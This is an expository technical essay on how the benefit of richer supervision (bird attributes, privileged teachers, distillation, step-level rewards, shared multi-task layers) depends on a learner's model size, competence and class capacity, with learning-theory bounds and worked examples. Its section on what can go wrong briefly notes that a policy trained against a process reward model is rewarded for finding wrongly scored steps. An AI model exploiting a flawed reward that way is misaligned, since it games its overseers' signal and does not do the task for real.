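# Why the value of richer supervision depends on the capacity of the learner

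## What richer supervision is and what capacity means

Supervised learning fits a model to examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer the model should give. That answer is often very short, but an example can also include a description of the input, a worked solution, or a mark for every step of an attempt. *Richer supervision* is any training signal that carries more information about an example than its final label or final reward. Researchers have tried it in image recognition and in teaching language models mathematics, mostly hoping that a model would need fewer examples. How well this works depends heavily on the model being trained.

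Bird photographs are a convenient running example. *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A species label picks one of 200 possibilities, so it carries at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. Each photograph also has 312 yes/no attributes describing features such as wing color and beak shape, which together carry at most 312 bits, about forty times as much. A written explanation can also identify which features matter. In an example from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), the explanation for a western grebe mentions its red eye, which distinguishes it from a Laysan albatross with similar plumage.

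A learner should need fewer examples if each one carries more bits. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) quantifies the possible reduction. For a standard type of classifier, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of examples N grows. If an oracle revealed how hard each training example was, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/N, and 100 examples could reduce it as much as 10,000 would without the oracle.

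Richer supervision has a mixed record. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time without attributes, 16.2% when it also predicted attributes as a side task, and between 19.9% and 24.3% when it had to predict the species from its predicted attributes.

Counting labels also overstates how much information they carry. Koh and colleagues kept 112 attributes and set them by majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species had the same 112 values. Once the table of values for each species is known, the attributes add zero bits to a photograph already labeled with its species. The table covers 200 species, so it adds at most 22,400 bits to the whole dataset, however many photographs there are. Text has a similar problem. Hendricks and colleagues used five sentences per photograph, which people had written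 as descriptions, not explanations, and a classifier given only a sentence named the right species 22% of the time.

### Four ways for extra structure to enter training

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ is the species, $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the attributes, and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The same attributes can enter training in different places.

They can be an *extra target*. The network computes shared internal features $h(x)$, from which one output $f$ predicts the species and further outputs $g_j$ predict the attributes:

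$$\ell(f(h(x)),\,y) + \lambda \sum_j \ell(g_j(h(x)),\,c_j)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count. The attribute outputs are not needed at test time, so the attributes can help only by changing $h$.

They can be an *input that only a teacher receives*. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced this setting in 2009 and called such an input *privileged information*: it is available during training and missing at test time. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, write out the usual method. A teacher model first learns to predict $y$ from the photograph together with the privileged information $z$. A student $g$, which receives only the photograph, then minimizes

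$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(g(x),\,y) + \lambda\,\ell(g(x),\,s)$$

where $s$ is the teacher's list of probabilities for the 200 species. If the teacher gives 70% to grebe and 20% to loon, the student learns something about which birds look alike. This is a case of *distillation*, which means training a student model to match the output probabilities or the texts of a teacher. With language models the student usually gets a loss on every token (a word or piece of a word).

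The extra structure can also consist of *intermediate steps that the model must produce*. A language model learns to write out a rationale, an explanation or chain of reasoning steps, and then the answer. If $w$ is that whole text and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for each next token, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(w_t \mid x,\, w_{<t})$$

The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues are the counterpart for images. They predict a bird's attributes, then predict its species from those attributes alone. A mistake about the beak therefore carries over into the species prediction, which cannot happen in the same way when attributes are only an additional training target.

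Lastly, the signal can be a *reward for each step*. Here the model makes its own attempts and no one shows it a correct one. Reinforcement learning calls the model a *policy*: given the problem and the steps so far, it assigns probabilities to the next step. A *reward* is a number that grades what the policy did, commonly 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the policy has sampled steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, training minimizes

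$$-\sum_k A_k \log \pi(s_k \mid x,\, s_{<k})$$

where $A_k$ is the credit for step $k$. Positive credit makes a step more likely and negative credit makes it less likely. With a reward per step the credits can differ; with one reward at the end, the simplest methods give every step the same credit.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used method of that simple kind. It samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and assigns the result as credit to every token in that answer. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25, so every token in a right answer gets a credit of 0.75, even tokens in an unhelpful detour, and every token in a wrong answer gets −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing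 from the question. *Iterative RandOpt* contrasts GRPO, which takes a step weighted by reward, with distillation, which fits reasoning traces with a supervised loss on each token.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) supplied the terms for two ways of grading solutions in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. *Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final answer only, and *process supervision* is feedback on each step. They also count imitation of human-written solutions as process supervision. A *process reward model* is a separate model that learns to score steps. Theirs learned from 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, or about six labels per solution instead of one, but again the labels carry less information than their number suggests. Annotators marked the first major mistake, and every later step counted as wrong, so a six-step solution has only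 seven possible markings, which carry at most 2.8 bits.

### More bits, worse result

An outcome reward carries very little information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised learning provides roughly one bit per token, while policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) provides about one bit per attempt. At that rate, a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields 320,000 bits, a tenth of the number of parameters in even a very small add-on to the model. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, finds the success of such training puzzling for this reason.

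In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a language model of about seven billion parameters and trained only an adapter, a set of 13 numbers that shifts the model's weights along fixed directions. The model began at 76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Training with GRPO and a reward for the right answer raised its score to 91%. Training it to imitate written solutions, with a loss on every token, raised its score to 83%. Imitation worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

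Their explanation is that the loss on each token of a written solution trains the model to fit irrelevant details, such as phrasing and layout, as well as the arithmetic, and 13 numbers are too few to do that. The reward correlates only with what makes answers right, and everything else averages out over repeated samples. They offer this as a hypothesis, and another cause is possible. The solutions came from outside the model, so imitating them also meant learning an unfamiliar style. Similar problems may also have appeared in the model family's pretraining data, which would leave little to learn from the reward. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more bits per example always help.

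### Three things called capacity

People who say that a learner "has the capacity" for a signal may have any of three properties in mind.

*Model size* is the number of parameters, or the width of the part of a network that several tasks share. *Competence* is how well the learner can do the task before the training in question, measured by its success rate. Larger models are usually more competent, but training can make a smaller model more competent than a larger one. In tests by Morris and colleagues, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters averaged 32.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, and 48.0% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A seven-billion-parameter model from the same family averaged 40.3% without that training, so the smaller model would be the more competent learner in any further training on mathematics.

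How much a model can learn from a pass/fail reward depends on how often it already succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and it learns nothing from the rest under GRPO. At a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. A weak model therefore has the most to gain from feedback on partial progress, if it can make some progress.

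*Class capacity* is a property of a set of functions, not of a single model, and measures how many different labelings the set can fit. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that functions in the set can label in every possible yes/no pattern. A set with high class capacity can fit noise, so finding a good function in it generally takes more data. The adapter shows how much class capacity can differ from the other two senses of capacity. Its 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, so it can produce at most 2²⁰⁸ different models, and for any yes/no question about their outputs the VC dimension is at most 208. The model underneath has billions of parameters and was competent from the start.

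### Usable information

Shannon's information theory measures how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. No learner is such an observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, each of which turns an input into probabilities and has the option of ignoring the input. The family's best achievable loss with input $X$ is

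$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the best achievable loss with no input. *Usable information* is the drop from one to the other:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the 200 species are equally common, the lowest expected loss without the photograph is 7.6 bits. If the best network in the family $\mathcal{V}$ reduces the loss to 1 bit with the photograph, the photograph holds 6.6 bits of usable information for that family. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon mutual information.

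Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted text, and the same example works with the bird labels. Suppose each photograph comes with its species name encrypted by RSA, a standard cipher, with fresh random padding each time. (Without the padding, only 200 ciphertexts would occur, and a learner could memorize them.) An observer with unlimited computing power can break the cipher and read the name. The loss falls from 7.6 bits to zero, so the ciphertext carries the full 7.6 bits of Shannon information. A family of networks that cannot carry out the decryption can still only guess, so for them the usable information is zero. If someone decrypts the name first, the usable information rises to 7.6 bits. Computation can therefore create usable information, although no processing of data can increase Shannon information.

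This definition is an imperfect guide to training because it uses the best predictor in the family, even if training would never find it. If the family includes a network with the secret key written into its weights, the ciphertext counts as fully usable, though no ordinary training run would find that key. A broad family also makes the quantity harder to estimate from a finite sample, because the predictor that best fits the sample may be overfitting.

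The other limit concerns privileged information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one input adds when a predictor already has another. This captures the teacher's advantage rather than the student's gain. If the privileged input is the species name in plain text, for example, it resolves everything the photograph leaves uncertain and the teacher becomes perfect, but its predictions are just the labels the student already had.

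An average can also hide examples that make a model's predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when, for instance, a misleading photograph makes a model predict the species worse than it would by guessing from species frequencies.

### Epiplexity

A later measure asks how much structure a bounded learner can take out of data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to a dataset $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one that minimizes

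$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. *Epiplexity* is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms. For that program, the second term is the randomness that remains for a learner with this time limit. In a conditional form for labeled photographs, the program receives the images and predicts only the labels.

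Data can have low epiplexity because it is too easy for a learner to predict or because it is too hard. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of simple cellular automata, rows of cells that update by a fixed rule, after 48 updates. The models mastered one very regular rule almost at once and never learned to predict another. They improved steadily over a long period only on a third, partly regular rule, which had high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues also proved that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for any learner limited to polynomial time, even though a short program produces it.

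The learner's budget moves these boundaries. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, add an explicit limit on parameters and describe a "Goldilocks Zone" of data neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. In Finzi and colleagues' chess experiments, putting the final board before the moves made games harder to predict and gave models more structure to learn, but the difference vanished at small compute budgets. More computing power can also lower epiplexity. On one automaton, models learned increasingly elaborate regularities as the budget grew, up to a threshold. Above it, a model that worked through the updates one by one did better, probably because it had found the automaton's short rule, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

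Epiplexity measures how much structure a network absorbs but not whether that structure is relevant, and a network can absorb a lot of structure about the lakes behind the birds. It is also awkward to use during training, because the simple estimate is the area under the training-loss curve above the final loss, which is known only at the end. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the current loss in place of the final one to choose data during a run, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) looks for a stand-in that takes less compute and that a model can optimize directly.

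### What can go wrong with a richer signal

A richer signal can fail to help for several reasons. The learner may be unable to use it, as with the encrypted species name. The learner may be able to use it but lack the capacity to fit the extra detail without doing worse on the task, which is how Morris and colleagues interpret their result with 13 parameters. The learner may also not need the signal. In a simulation that Provodin and colleagues reran, a privileged teacher raised a student's accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples, but with 2,000 the student reached 95% alone. Finally, the learner may exploit the signal's flaws. A process reward model will sometimes score a bad step as good, and a policy that trains against it is rewarded for finding such steps. A larger or more competent learner should have less trouble decoding a signal and fitting the extra detail, but it is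 also more likely to do well without the signal and probably better at finding the steps that the model wrongly rewards.

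## Theorems about extra inputs and extra targets

Theorems about privileged information guarantee a gain only when the class of functions that may use the extra input has low capacity. Theorems about extra targets mostly concern the width of the layer that several tasks share, and they guarantee a gain only when that layer is narrow.

### Predicting how hard each example is

Vapnik proposed a method called SVM+ in 2006, and Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, gave it its first experiments and error bounds. It extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Suppose the classes are grebes ($y = +1$) and loons ($y = -1$), and the classifier gives each photograph a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Training aims for $y f(x) \ge 1$ on every example, so that each bird lies on the correct side with room to spare. The *slack*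 of an example is the amount by which it misses this target:

$$\xi = \max(0,\; 1 - y f(x))$$

A slack of 0 means the example meets the target, and a slack above 1 means the classifier gets the example wrong. An ordinary SVM minimizes $\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i$, where the constant $C$ sets the balance between small weights and low total slack.

How fast such a classifier learns depends on whether it can fit the training data perfectly. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the standard bounds for $n$ examples and a class with VC dimension $h$. If some function in the class makes no training errors, its true error is at most of order $h/n$. If every function makes training errors, the true error can exceed the training error by order $\sqrt{h/n}$. At $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring $h$ and constant factors, $1/n$ is 0.0001 and $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01.

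Knowing the slacks in advance turns the slow rate into the fast one. Vapnik and Izmailov explain this by counting unknowns. An SVM uses $n$ examples to estimate $N$ weights when it can separate the data, but when it can't, it must also estimate $n$ slacks, so it always has more unknowns than examples. Supplying the slacks of the best classifier would leave only the $N$ weights to estimate. The fast rate with known slacks is a theorem, but Vapnik and Izmailov call their explanation of it a guess.

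Suppose the best classifier gets 20% of photographs wrong, because the birds in them are far away, and a rival gets 21% wrong, often on different photographs. To reject the rival, a learner must compare two error rates that each fluctuate by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ photographs, so with 10,000 photographs it can barely detect a difference of one percentage point. If the learner knows which photographs the best classifier gets wrong, it can reject any rival that makes even one mistake on the others. A rival that makes such mistakes on a share $\varepsilon$ of all photographs escapes rejection after $n$ examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 10,000 photographs, that probability is about 1 in 22,000.

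No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information $x^*$ with a *correcting function*. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (2010), write the problem as

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,d}\; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C\sum_i (w^* \cdot x_i^* + d)$$

subject to $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 - (w^* \cdot x_i^* + d)$ and $w^* \cdot x_i^* + d \ge 0$ for every example. The correcting function $w^* \cdot x^* + d$ takes the place of the slack, and the constant $\gamma$ limits how complicated it can be. Suppose annotators noted how much of each bird is hidden. If the slack grows in proportion to the hidden share, then a correcting function with two parameters replaces 10,000 unknown slacks. At test time the learner discards it and keeps only $w$ and $b$.

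This works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the correcting function must itself be quick to learn. For SVM+-style learning, Vapnik and Izmailov give a bound with a fast term of order $(h + h^*)/n$, where $h^*$ is the VC dimension of the correcting functions. But the bound also includes a quantity that depends on the correcting function the learner finds, and this quantity normally approaches its best value only at the slow rate $\sqrt{h^*/n}$. They say that a well-chosen privileged space can give a faster rate, and that choosing one is the skill of a good teacher.

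Pechyony and Vapnik prove a $1/n$ rate under stronger assumptions. Some correcting function must reproduce the best classifier's losses on every example that can occur. If none does, the bound still shrinks quickly, but toward a worse error. The constant in the bound must also stay moderate, but it becomes large when some candidates have nearly the lowest error but behave very differently from the best one.

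They also construct a small problem in which privileged information provably helps. All inputs fall on four points of a line, and the classifiers are thresholds. The best threshold has error $1/4 - 2\varepsilon$, and a quite different one has error $1/4 + \varepsilon$. Without privileged information, the guaranteed $1/n$ rate starts only after about $1/(18\varepsilon^2)$ examples. That is 556 examples when the error rates are 23% and 26%, and about 55,600 when they are 24.8% and 25.1%. With privileged information designed for the purpose, the learner gets the $1/n$ rate much earlier. The example shows that such information can exist, but real annotations may not resemble it.

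The same logic extends beyond SVMs. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, state the condition directly: the teacher helps when its correcting functions have much smaller capacity than the student's class of classifiers. They also analyze the teacher-student method in which a student copies the probabilities of a privileged teacher. Write $|\mathcal{F}_s|$ and $|\mathcal{F}_t|$ for the class capacities of student and teacher. Alone, the student's excess error is of order $|\mathcal{F}_s|/\sqrt{n}$. With a teacher that learns at the fast rate, it is of order

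$$\frac{|\mathcal{F}_s|}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{|\mathcal{F}_t|}{n}$$

plus whatever error remains because the teacher's class misses the truth or the student's class cannot express the teacher. The exponent $\alpha$, between 1/2 and 1, is the rate at which the student learns from the teacher.

The teacher's value depends mostly on $\alpha$. With a student capacity of 10, a teacher capacity of 1 and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and the remaining errors, the bound for the student alone is 0.1. Adding the teacher changes it to 0.0011 if $\alpha = 1$, but to 0.1001 if $\alpha = 1/2$, so a teacher that learns quickly doesn't help if the student copies it slowly. Lopez-Paz and colleagues believe that $\alpha$ usually exceeds 1/2, because a list of probabilities contains more information than a label, but do not prove it. Their inequality also implies that a teacher helps most when data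 are scarce. That agrees with the simulation that Provodin and colleagues reran, where a student with 2,000 examples no longer needed a teacher.

"Smaller teacher" here means smaller class capacity, which reverses the usual arrangement in distillation, where a large network learns from plentiful data and a small one copies it. A privileged teacher has to learn from the same few examples as the student, so it needs an input that makes the task simple. In Lopez-Paz and colleagues' example, the student classifies images of biopsies and the teacher reads an oncologist's report on each image. A few words in the report may be enough for a diagnosis that would require a complicated function of the pixels.

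### When the privileged class is too large

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, ask how large the teacher's class can be before the guarantee disappears. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the function with the lowest average training loss. Privileged ERM, which Pechyony and Vapnik introduced as a generalization of SVM+, chooses a classifier $h$ and a correcting function $\phi$ together. For yes/no labels, Sharoni and Sabato study the version

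$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H},\, \phi \in \Phi}\; \sum_i \max\{\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne y_i],\; \phi(x_i^*)\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Setting $\phi(x_i^*) = 1$ means ignoring example $i$. Ignoring an example costs as much as getting it wrong, but the classifier is then free to do anything on it. This would suit crowd-sourced labels, for instance, if the privileged information showed which annotators were careless.

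The guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the combined losses. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that it equals the sum of the dimensions of the two classes. Sharoni and Sabato refute this with three examples, all with true label 0, so that $h$ is wrong wherever it outputs 1. Writing the outputs on the three examples as a string, they take

$$\mathcal{H} = \{000,\, 001,\, 100,\, 110\}, \qquad \Phi = \{000,\, 001,\, 010,\, 101\}$$

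Each class has VC dimension 1, because it can give some single example either value but cannot produce all four combinations of values on any pair of examples. No function in $\mathcal{H}$ outputs 01 (0 on the first example and 1 on the second) on the first and second examples, 11 on the first and third, or 11 on the second and third. In $\Phi$ the missing combinations are 11 on the first and second examples, 10 on the first and third, and 11 on the second and third.

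The combined loss on an example is 1 if either function outputs 1 there. Every one of the eight possible loss patterns then occurs:

| Combined losses | Classifier $h$ | Correcting function $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 011 | 001 | 010 |
| 100 | 100 | 000 |
| 101 | 000 | 101 |
| 110 | 110 | 000 |
| 111 | 110 | 001 |

The combination therefore has dimension 3, not 2. Using $d$ separate copies of the triplet gives two classes of dimension $d$ whose combination has dimension $3d$. The original proof has two quantifiers in the wrong order. Sharoni and Sabato replace the claim with an upper bound of about $13.77(d + d^* + 1)$, where $d$ and $d^*$ are the dimensions of $\mathcal{H}$ and $\Phi$. For the three-point example the bound is about 41, far above the true dimension of 3, but it still implies that the combined dimension is at most a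 constant multiple of $d + d^*$.

A constant factor of that size would not by itself remove the benefit of privileged information. Sharoni and Sabato find a more serious limit when they compare the best available guarantees for Privileged ERM and ordinary ERM. Privileged ERM cannot lower the training error, because the examples it ignores plus the mistakes it still makes total at least as many as the mistakes ordinary ERM makes. Any advantage must therefore come from a tighter bound on the gap between training error and true error.

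In the most favorable case, $\phi$ ignores exactly the examples that the best-fitting classifier gets wrong. Let those be a share $\hat\varepsilon$ of the training set. Apart from terms that shrink roughly as $1/n$, the allowances are then

$$\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon \cdot \frac{8 d \log(n+1)}{n}} \;\text{ for ordinary ERM,} \qquad \sqrt{\hat\varepsilon \cdot \frac{8 d^* \log(n+1)}{n}} \;\text{ for Privileged ERM.}$$

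If $d = 100$ and $d^* = 4$, privileged information cuts the main allowance by a factor of five. If $d^* = 100$, the main allowance stays the same and the extra $1/n$ terms make the guarantee worse. The rate is slow in both cases because the learner has to estimate how often $\phi$ will ignore an example. Sharoni and Sabato construct distributions for which no guarantee covering all of $\Phi$ can avoid this slow term. Pechyony and Vapnik get a fast rate by making assumptions about the distribution.

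More generally, they prove that the privileged guarantee can match the ordinary one only if $d^*$ is at most about $2.25\,d$. Their sufficient condition is stricter and requires $d^* \le d$. It never holds when some classifier fits the training data perfectly, because ordinary ERM already learns at the fast rate in that case.

This rules out a guarantee in cases where privileged information looks most attractive. A researcher might train a bird classifier with high-resolution photographs and deploy it in the field on low-resolution ones. The sharper image contains more information about the bird, but a class of functions that can exploit all of it will usually have high capacity. A note about whether the beak is visible contains much less information but fits the theorem better. The guarantee depends on whether a simple function of the extra input can identify the hard examples.

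Sharoni and Sabato still see a computational use for high-capacity information. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is often intractable, so learners minimize an easier *surrogate loss*, such as the total slack of an SVM. A surrogate can give a few strange examples too much influence. For example, a mislabeled photograph with a score of 9 on the wrong side has a slack of 10 but is only one mistake. If privileged information identifies such outliers, removing them could bring the surrogate closer to the real objective and lower the training error. They leave this for future work. They also cite a proof that an SVM with a suitable weight on each example can reproduce any SVM+ solution, which fits the idea that privileged information acts by changing how much each example counts.

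### Potential and realization

VC dimension depends only on which functions a class contains, so it doesn't reflect where training starts or which functions training favors. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible measure. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that has a *prior* probability distribution over predictors before seeing the sample. Training shifts this to a *posterior* distribution that favors predictors with low training loss. The complexity term in the bound is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

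Bokov and colleagues separate two questions. The *potential* of privileged information is the gain for an ideal predictor that keeps the extra input at test time. Its *realization* is the part of that gain that survives once the input is gone. For potential, they compare an ideal learner that always has the privileged input with one that never has it. The bound on the first learner's error is lower exactly when

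$$\hat r_{\text{never}} - \hat r_{\text{always}} \;>\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{always}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{never}}}{\lambda}$$

where $\hat r$ is the average training loss and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors predictors that fit the data. The fall in training risk has to exceed the added complexity cost. Suppose $\lambda = 1{,}000$, the privileged input lowers the training risk from 0.20 to 0.15, and it raises the divergence from 50 to 80. The fall is 0.05 and the added cost is 30/1,000 = 0.03, so the privileged learner has the better bound.

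The difference multiplied by $\lambda$ is $50 - 30 = 20$, which is the indicator that Bokov and colleagues propose. It can be computed from averages over the prior, without training either learner. Whether the gain is realized depends on how much removing the privileged input raises the training risk. If the risk rises by 0.01, the loss is 10 after multiplying by $\lambda$. This is less than 20, so the deployed predictor still has a better bound than one trained without the extra input. If the risk rises by 0.04, the loss is 40, and this test no longer guarantees an improvement.

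A natural way to remove the privileged input is to average the predictor over the privileged values that are plausible for a given photograph. That requires knowing how the privileged information depends on the photograph. The theory assumes this relationship is fixed before the learner sees the sample, but in practice it may be as hard to learn as the original task. For example, if the privileged input is the species name, knowing which names are plausible for each photograph would solve the original task.

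Bokov and colleagues tested the indicator on two small problems. In the first, the learner estimated a mixture of two clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was the cluster each point came from. They varied how much the clusters overlapped and averaged over 14 datasets per setting. The indicator's correlation with the improvement on test data was 0.911. In the second, 50 points had noisy labels near a circular boundary, and the privileged information was an estimate of each point's distance from that boundary. As they made the estimate less reliable, the indicator and the gain in accuracy both fell to about zero.

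These tests support the indicator as a diagnostic, with some reservations. The theorem requires bounded loss functions, but the tests used unbounded ones. Removing the privileged input was trivial in both problems because the learners with and without it had the same parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about realization. Proving that one learner does better also requires a lower bound on the other's error, since two upper bounds can be in the opposite order from the true errors. Bokov and colleagues derive a condition for that stronger conclusion, which replaces the difference between the two complexity penalties with their sum. In the example above, that sum is 130/1,000 = 0.13 before further terms, so a fall of 0.05 in training risk is too small to meet the condition.

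### Shared layers and interference

Extra targets raise a different problem. The learner never has to do without an input, but several tasks compete for the same internal features. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, study a linear version with $k$ tasks. A shared matrix $B$ turns an input with $d$ numbers into $r$ features, and each task $i$ has its own output weights $A_i$. Training minimizes

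$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \| X_i B A_i - y_i \|^2$$

where $X_i$ contains the inputs for task $i$ and $y_i$ its labels. Trained alone, task $i$ would find some best weight vector $\theta_i$.

If $r$ is at least $k$, the shared layer can store $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_k$ side by side, and each output can select its own. Each task then reaches the same minimum-loss solution it could reach alone, so nothing transfers. This hurts a task that has few examples and would have benefited from the other tasks' data. If $r$ is smaller than $k$, the tasks have to share features. Sharing may help them, but a layer that is too narrow may also force them into a poor compromise.

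The simplest case has two tasks and $r = 1$. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be vectors of length 1 with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions. The shared layer can hold only one direction, although each task can rescale it. If the tasks are equally large and the angle is below 90°, the best direction lies halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Each task then loses a fraction $\sin^2(\varphi/2)$ of its signal, which is about 0.03 at 20° and 0.41 at 80°.

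But sharing also pools the tasks' data. If each task has $m$ examples and label noise with variance $\sigma^2$, estimating $d$ weights separately adds an error of roughly $d\sigma^2/m$ per task. The shared model has $d + 1$ free parameters across both tasks, which reduces this error to about $(d+1)\sigma^2/(2m)$ per task. With $d = 100$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $m = 500$, it falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Sharing therefore helps at 20°, where it adds only 0.03 of error, but at 80° it adds four times as much error as it removes. With 5,000 examples per task, pooling removes only 0.01, so sharing hurts even at 20°. The same extra target can therefore cause positive transfer on a small dataset and negative transfer on a large one.

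The compromise depends on the weight given to the extra target. If the second task counts one tenth as much as the first and the angle between them is 80°, the best shared direction lies only about 1° from $\theta_1$, and the loss on the first task falls from 0.41 to about 0.0004. The second task then has little effect on the shared layer, so it cannot help much either. Wu and colleagues solve the general case in which all tasks have the same inputs, such as predicting species and attributes from the same photographs. The shared layer keeps the $r$ directions that account for most of the weighted variation in the labels. If 112 attributes have substantial weight and the layer is narrow, they can displace a feature that only the species task needs.

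Transfer between tasks depends on their inputs as well as the angle between their weight vectors. Wu and colleagues simulated tasks whose weight vectors were about 16° apart. An extra task helped when its inputs varied mostly in the same directions as those of the main task. When they varied in different directions, the extra task hurt until it had many examples, because data can determine a weight vector only along directions in which the inputs vary. Their theorem guarantees a good estimate from enough extra-task data, but its requirements are strict. If the main task's inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, the two weight vectors must be within 2° of each other.

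Wu and colleagues varied the width of an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, from 5 to 500 on six text classification tasks, including the sentiment of reviews and the type of a question. The best widths for six separate networks added up to 1,205, while the best network shared across all six tasks had a width of 100. The shared network's average accuracy was 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for the separate networks. But it was less accurate at classifying question types (78.7%, down from 85.7%) and at judging whether a sentence is subjective (89.5%, down from 91.5%).

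This fits the prediction that the best shared width is below the total for separate models, but it is a weak test. No shared network was as wide as 1,205, and four of the six separate networks did best at widths above 100. The best widths for the separate networks ranged from 5 to 500, which suggests that accuracy was not very sensitive to width or that the search was noisy. In another test, Wu and colleagues gave each task a small matrix that realigned its inputs before the shared part of BERT-large, a 24-layer language model. This raised the average score on five language tasks by 2.35%, so at least some interference came from how the tasks used the shared layers, not just from the size of those layers.

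### Capacity and redundancy

Whether tasks fit into a shared layer also depends on how much their labels have in common. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives an inequality for this. Let $Z$ be the shared features, and suppose they carry at most $C$ bits of information about the input. If there are $T$ labels $Y_1, \ldots, Y_T$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z; Y_t) \;\le\; C + \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y_t) - H(Y_1, \ldots, Y_T)$$

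Here $I(Z; Y_t)$ is the Shannon information that the features carry about label $t$, and $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The difference between the two entropy terms on the right is the *redundancy* of the labels. It is zero when the labels are independent and grows as they overlap.

The proof starts from the fact that the information $Z$ carries about each label is $H(Y_t) - H(Y_t \mid Z)$. The uncertainties about single labels add up to at least the uncertainty about all of them together, so the sum of $H(Y_t \mid Z)$ over the labels is at least $H(Y_1, \ldots, Y_T \mid Z)$. The left side is therefore at most the redundancy plus the information $Z$ carries about the labels jointly. That joint information cannot exceed the information $Z$ carries about the input, which is at most $C$.

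Suppose a shared layer with one bit is used to predict two yes/no labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. If the labels are independent, the layer's information about the first label plus its information about the second is at most one bit, so it cannot predict both perfectly. If the labels are identical, their redundancy is one bit, which raises the bound to two bits, so the same bit can predict both. With $T$ independent labels that each need $b$ bits, the shared layer needs at least $Tb$ bits. Adding such labels without adding capacity must eventually make some predictions worse.

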